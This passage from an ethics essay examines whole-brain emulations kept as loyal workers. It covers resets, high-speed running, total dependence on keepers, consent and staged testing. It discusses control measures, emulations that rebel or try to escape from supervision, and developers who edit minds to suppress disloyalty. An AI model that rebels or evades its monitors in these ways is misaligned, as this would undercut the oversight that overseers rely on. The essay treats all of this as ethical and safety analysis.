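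If replacing worn-out emulations with earlier versions worked, a series of copies might stay competent and loyal for years. This would not make the mind they share resilient, because no worn-out copy would ever recover. Similarly, an army that could replace every rifleman each morning with his rested self from the first week would have excellent soldiers on day 200, but it would not learn whether a man can stand 200 days of combat.

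This is mostly good for safety, because the project would need only people who can bear a day or a week of hardship rather than decades, and there is much better evidence that such people exist. It is worse for wellbeing. If every run ends with a miserable hour, a thousand runs contain a thousand miserable hours, even though no fresh copy remembers any of them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would imply that the total misery grows with each run even if it is forgotten.

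Resetting also has limits as a safety measure. It works best for jobs that can be finished between two resets. An emulation that spends years on one problem has to remember its work, so Shulman proposes saving a new state after it has learned what it needs. But that state will also contain any weariness or resentment that built up during the learning.

A reset emulation also can't build up experience of coping with hardship. The prisoners in Hanoi learned over time how to give in and start again, but an emulation repeatedly reset to its first week would forget anything it had learned since then.

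Resetting an emulation also cannot remove a reason for disloyalty that the emulation can work out again from what it sees, such as a calendar that has jumped ahead by three years. Each run is another opportunity to work it out. If an emulation has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding to rebel in each run, and the runs are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of deciding to rebel at least once in 10,000 runs.

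### Nearly three years in a day

Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of the computation. At 1,000 times human speed, the 520 days of the Moscow Mars simulation would pass in

520 × 24 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12.5 hours

A supervisor could start the mission in the evening and find it finished the next morning. Each day for the supervisor would be 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, for the emulation.

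Running a thousand times faster than a human brain would make ordinary contact with the outside world almost impossible. If someone outside spoke at 150 words a minute, the emulation would wait nearly seven minutes for each word. A supervisor's twenty-minute coffee break would last two weeks for the emulation, as long as the communications blackout in NASA's second Mars simulation. If the emulation sent a complaint at five on Friday afternoon, and someone read it at nine on Monday morning, the emulation would have waited more than seven years.

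The project could slow an emulation down to talk to its family. During an hour's call at normal speed, it would miss about six weeks of its colleagues' time. Gizmodo raises the question of whether emulations would have a right to live in real time.

Speed by itself wouldn't necessarily damage an emulated brain, which can't sense how fast its computer is running. A group of fast emulations could keep one another company, as winter crews do in Antarctica, but they would gradually lose everyone they had known outside. An emulation could also break down and try to escape during a human supervisor's lunch break. The project would therefore have to trust automatic monitors, or other emulations running at the same speed, to supervise it.

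Running emulations at high speed also makes it easy to demand more years of experience from them than any human has lived, and there is no record of how a human mind copes after 200 years.

### Complete dependence on the keepers

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulation could depend on someone in this way for nearly everything, including its next moment of existence. Chomanski compares it to a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's mind and might never grow out of its dependence.

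Prisoners of war were less exposed to their captors than an emulation would be to whoever controlled its computer. The guards in Hanoi could hurt a man terribly, but they could not read his thoughts or restore him to the day before he decided to resist. The prisoners' tapping code depended on some privacy, whereas anyone with access to an emulation's computer could read all its messages. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg writes that such a person could also erase or change the emulation's mental states, or copy it without its knowledge. Many locked-in patients are happy even though they rely on others for almost everything, but their carers can't edit their minds.

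Chomanski argues that whether creating emulations is wrong depends on the institutions that restrain whoever has power over them. In one of his thought experiments, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, with a device in its body that would let a man called Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everybody in his world always acted justly, but not if people there were selfish and cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, which is why his answer depends on institutions.

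The definition also suggests how to make dependence less extreme. An emulation is less vulnerable if several independent parties can give it what it needs and none can withhold it at will. For example, an emulation with a complaint could have the right to move to a computer that someone else runs. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over a single central one. These arrangements would probably improve emulations' wellbeing, but a project that feared disloyalty would hesitate to let them leave.

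### What an emulation could be spared

Emulation could also remove hardships that people in the human cases could not avoid. Lack of food caused much of the misery in Minnesota, and lack of sleep caused many of the interns' mistakes. An emulation would need no food, and a reset could make it rested again, if it receives the signals of a healthy body. It could not freeze or catch dysentery. It could have a house with a garden, while the volunteers in Houston had no windows.

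Sandberg, quoted by MacSurfer, suggested that virtual painkillers for emulated animals might be "way better" than real ones, and the idea should apply to people as well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, warn that permanently disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably impair its ability to function. A project could avoid much of this problem by never injuring the virtual body. An emulation that is not in pain needs no editing, so it is still the kind of mind whose behaviour has been observed in humans.

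Supervisors could also watch the emulated brain for signs of distress and pause it if they saw any. This could be a big improvement on human workplaces, where supervisors often miss depression and exhausted people misjudge their own condition.

Bradley and Saad worry that an emulation might enter states so far outside the normal human range that nobody could tell whether it was suffering. This should be less of a problem for an unedited copy of a healthy volunteer, whose brain states would mostly be familiar. Their second worry is that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself, and this is just as serious for a copy of a volunteer as for any other emulation. They also raise the possibility of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or even imagine, and nobody would know how to design a monitor to detect these.

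With these comforts, some emulations could have an easier life than an Antarctic winter crew. An emulation that lived at normal speed with friends, interesting work and a date of return would have most of what helped people in the human cases, without the polar night. But comfort would do little for an emulation that found out the people running it had lied to it. The third step of the resilience argument, that an emulation's conditions would be no worse than known hardships, therefore depends heavily on the choices of whoever runs the emulation.

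### Emma, who was never anybody's copy

Bradley and Saad build their argument around an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company named OpenMind creates late this century. Once Emma can think coherently, OpenMind tests whether she stays loyal through social exclusion, betrayal or bereavement. At first she sometimes doesn't, so the company adjusts her brain's parameters until the problem is mostly gone. It also resets her often, partly because her performance drops drastically after about a hundred subjective years.

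Bradley and Saad invented Emma to illustrate ten ways of wronging an AI system, and they deny that her story predicts what would happen to a typical emulation. Her fictional disloyalty is therefore not evidence that hardship makes emulations disloyal.

OpenMind creates Emma from an average of thousands of people's brain scans rather than by copying one volunteer. She then spends the equivalent of millions of years in confused states, some of them like dreaming or psychosis, before she can think clearly. Even if Emma's story were true, it would be poor evidence of how a faithful copy of one steady person would react to a betrayal.

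The story is more useful as a warning about developers. A company whose emulations turned against it after a betrayal could stop betraying them, or it could edit them until they no longer minded. Editing might well be cheaper, but the track record that made emulations worth trusting would no longer apply to the edited ones, and *Human Minds are Fragile* warned about this kind of change.

### Does the original's consent bind the emulation?

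An emulation of a volunteer would wake up remembering that it had agreed to these conditions. There is some reason to hold it to that agreement. People have to keep promises they made years ago, and a newly woken emulation has changed less than the volunteer would in an ordinary month. Bostrom and Shulman think being emulated can count as survival, in which case the emulation is the person who made the promise.

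Chomanski objects that a mind can't accept or refuse its vulnerable position before it exists. This objection is strong for minds that developers build from scratch, but weaker for a copy of an adult who consented after thinking it over, at least if the copy and the adult are the same person.

The agreement has other weaknesses. Nobody knows what it is like to be the fortieth copy of oneself, so nobody can tell a volunteer what to expect. The men in Minnesota had a milder version of this problem. One volunteer's signature would also commit every copy the project chose to run. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but that consent is not reliable protection. They worry especially about unusually compliant individuals who copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass". A project that selects volunteers for endurance and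 loyalty would be looking for rather similar people.

Bradley and Saad add that informed consent conflicts with safety tests that depend on deceiving the emulation. A volunteer could agree beforehand to some deception, as patients in drug trials accept that they may get a placebo. Those patients eventually find out, but an emulation might never know whether it was still in a test. Bradley and Saad also note that consent at one time does not guarantee consent later.

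The volunteer's consent is therefore better understood as permitting someone to start an emulation than as obliging the emulation to continue, so each copy would need its own right to stop.

Resetting could make that right worthless. Suppose a copy agrees to continue only one time in ten, depending on its mood and on how the supervisor asks. If the project resets the copy after every refusal and asks again, the project has a 90 percent chance of getting a yes within 22 attempts. The copy that finally agrees will believe that nobody has asked it before.

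To prevent this, the project would have to keep a record of refusals and show it to every new copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of later modifications and approve or veto them. A project could extend this to working conditions by starting a copy from the state saved on the first day, showing it how the later copies were doing, and letting it decide whether the work should go on.

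A right to stop is of little use to an emulation that regards deletion as death if deletion is the only way to stop. The project could store the emulation instead, but Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups. Sandberg, in the Gizmodo article, also worries about emulations that have lives not worth living or can't express their wishes. A damaged emulation that couldn't ask to stop would need somebody else to ask on its behalf.

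### Cautious ways to find out

Researchers could begin with animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to work out which biological details matter. They want validated emulations of these animals before anyone invests heavily in mammals. If researchers later managed to emulate a mouse, they could test the aspect of fidelity that matters most for resilience by checking whether it reacts to isolation and prolonged stress as living mice do.

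An emulated mouse might suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals, under which an experiment too cruel for a real mouse would also be too cruel for an emulated one.

The first human emulation should have the best conditions anyone can arrange. It should be the only copy and run at normal speed in a convincing body and a familiar home, with daily visits from people it loves and the power to stop whenever it likes. If it became ill even under these conditions, the most likely causes would be a flaw in the emulation or distress at being one. Evidence about soldiers and prisoners would help little in either case.

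If the emulation stayed well for a year, the project could change one condition at a time, with the emulation's agreement. It might run the emulation at twice normal speed for a week, then at ten times, always with company at the same speed. It might introduce a second copy, or reset the emulation to its state an hour earlier if it had agreed to lose that hour. An outside body should be able to halt the tests at any point.

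Such tests could separate influences that occur together in the human cases. For instance, they could show whether a fast emulation with good company still suffers from losing touch with the outside world. They would reveal less about loyalty, because a well-treated emulation has little reason to rebel. They would also begin with one person, whose reactions might not be typical.

Harm that appears late, as it did in the Israeli prisoners, would be the hardest to rule out. Even if emulations ran at ten times human speed, a project would have to wait three years to see harm that takes thirty years to appear in humans, and a developer with rivals might not be willing to wait that long.
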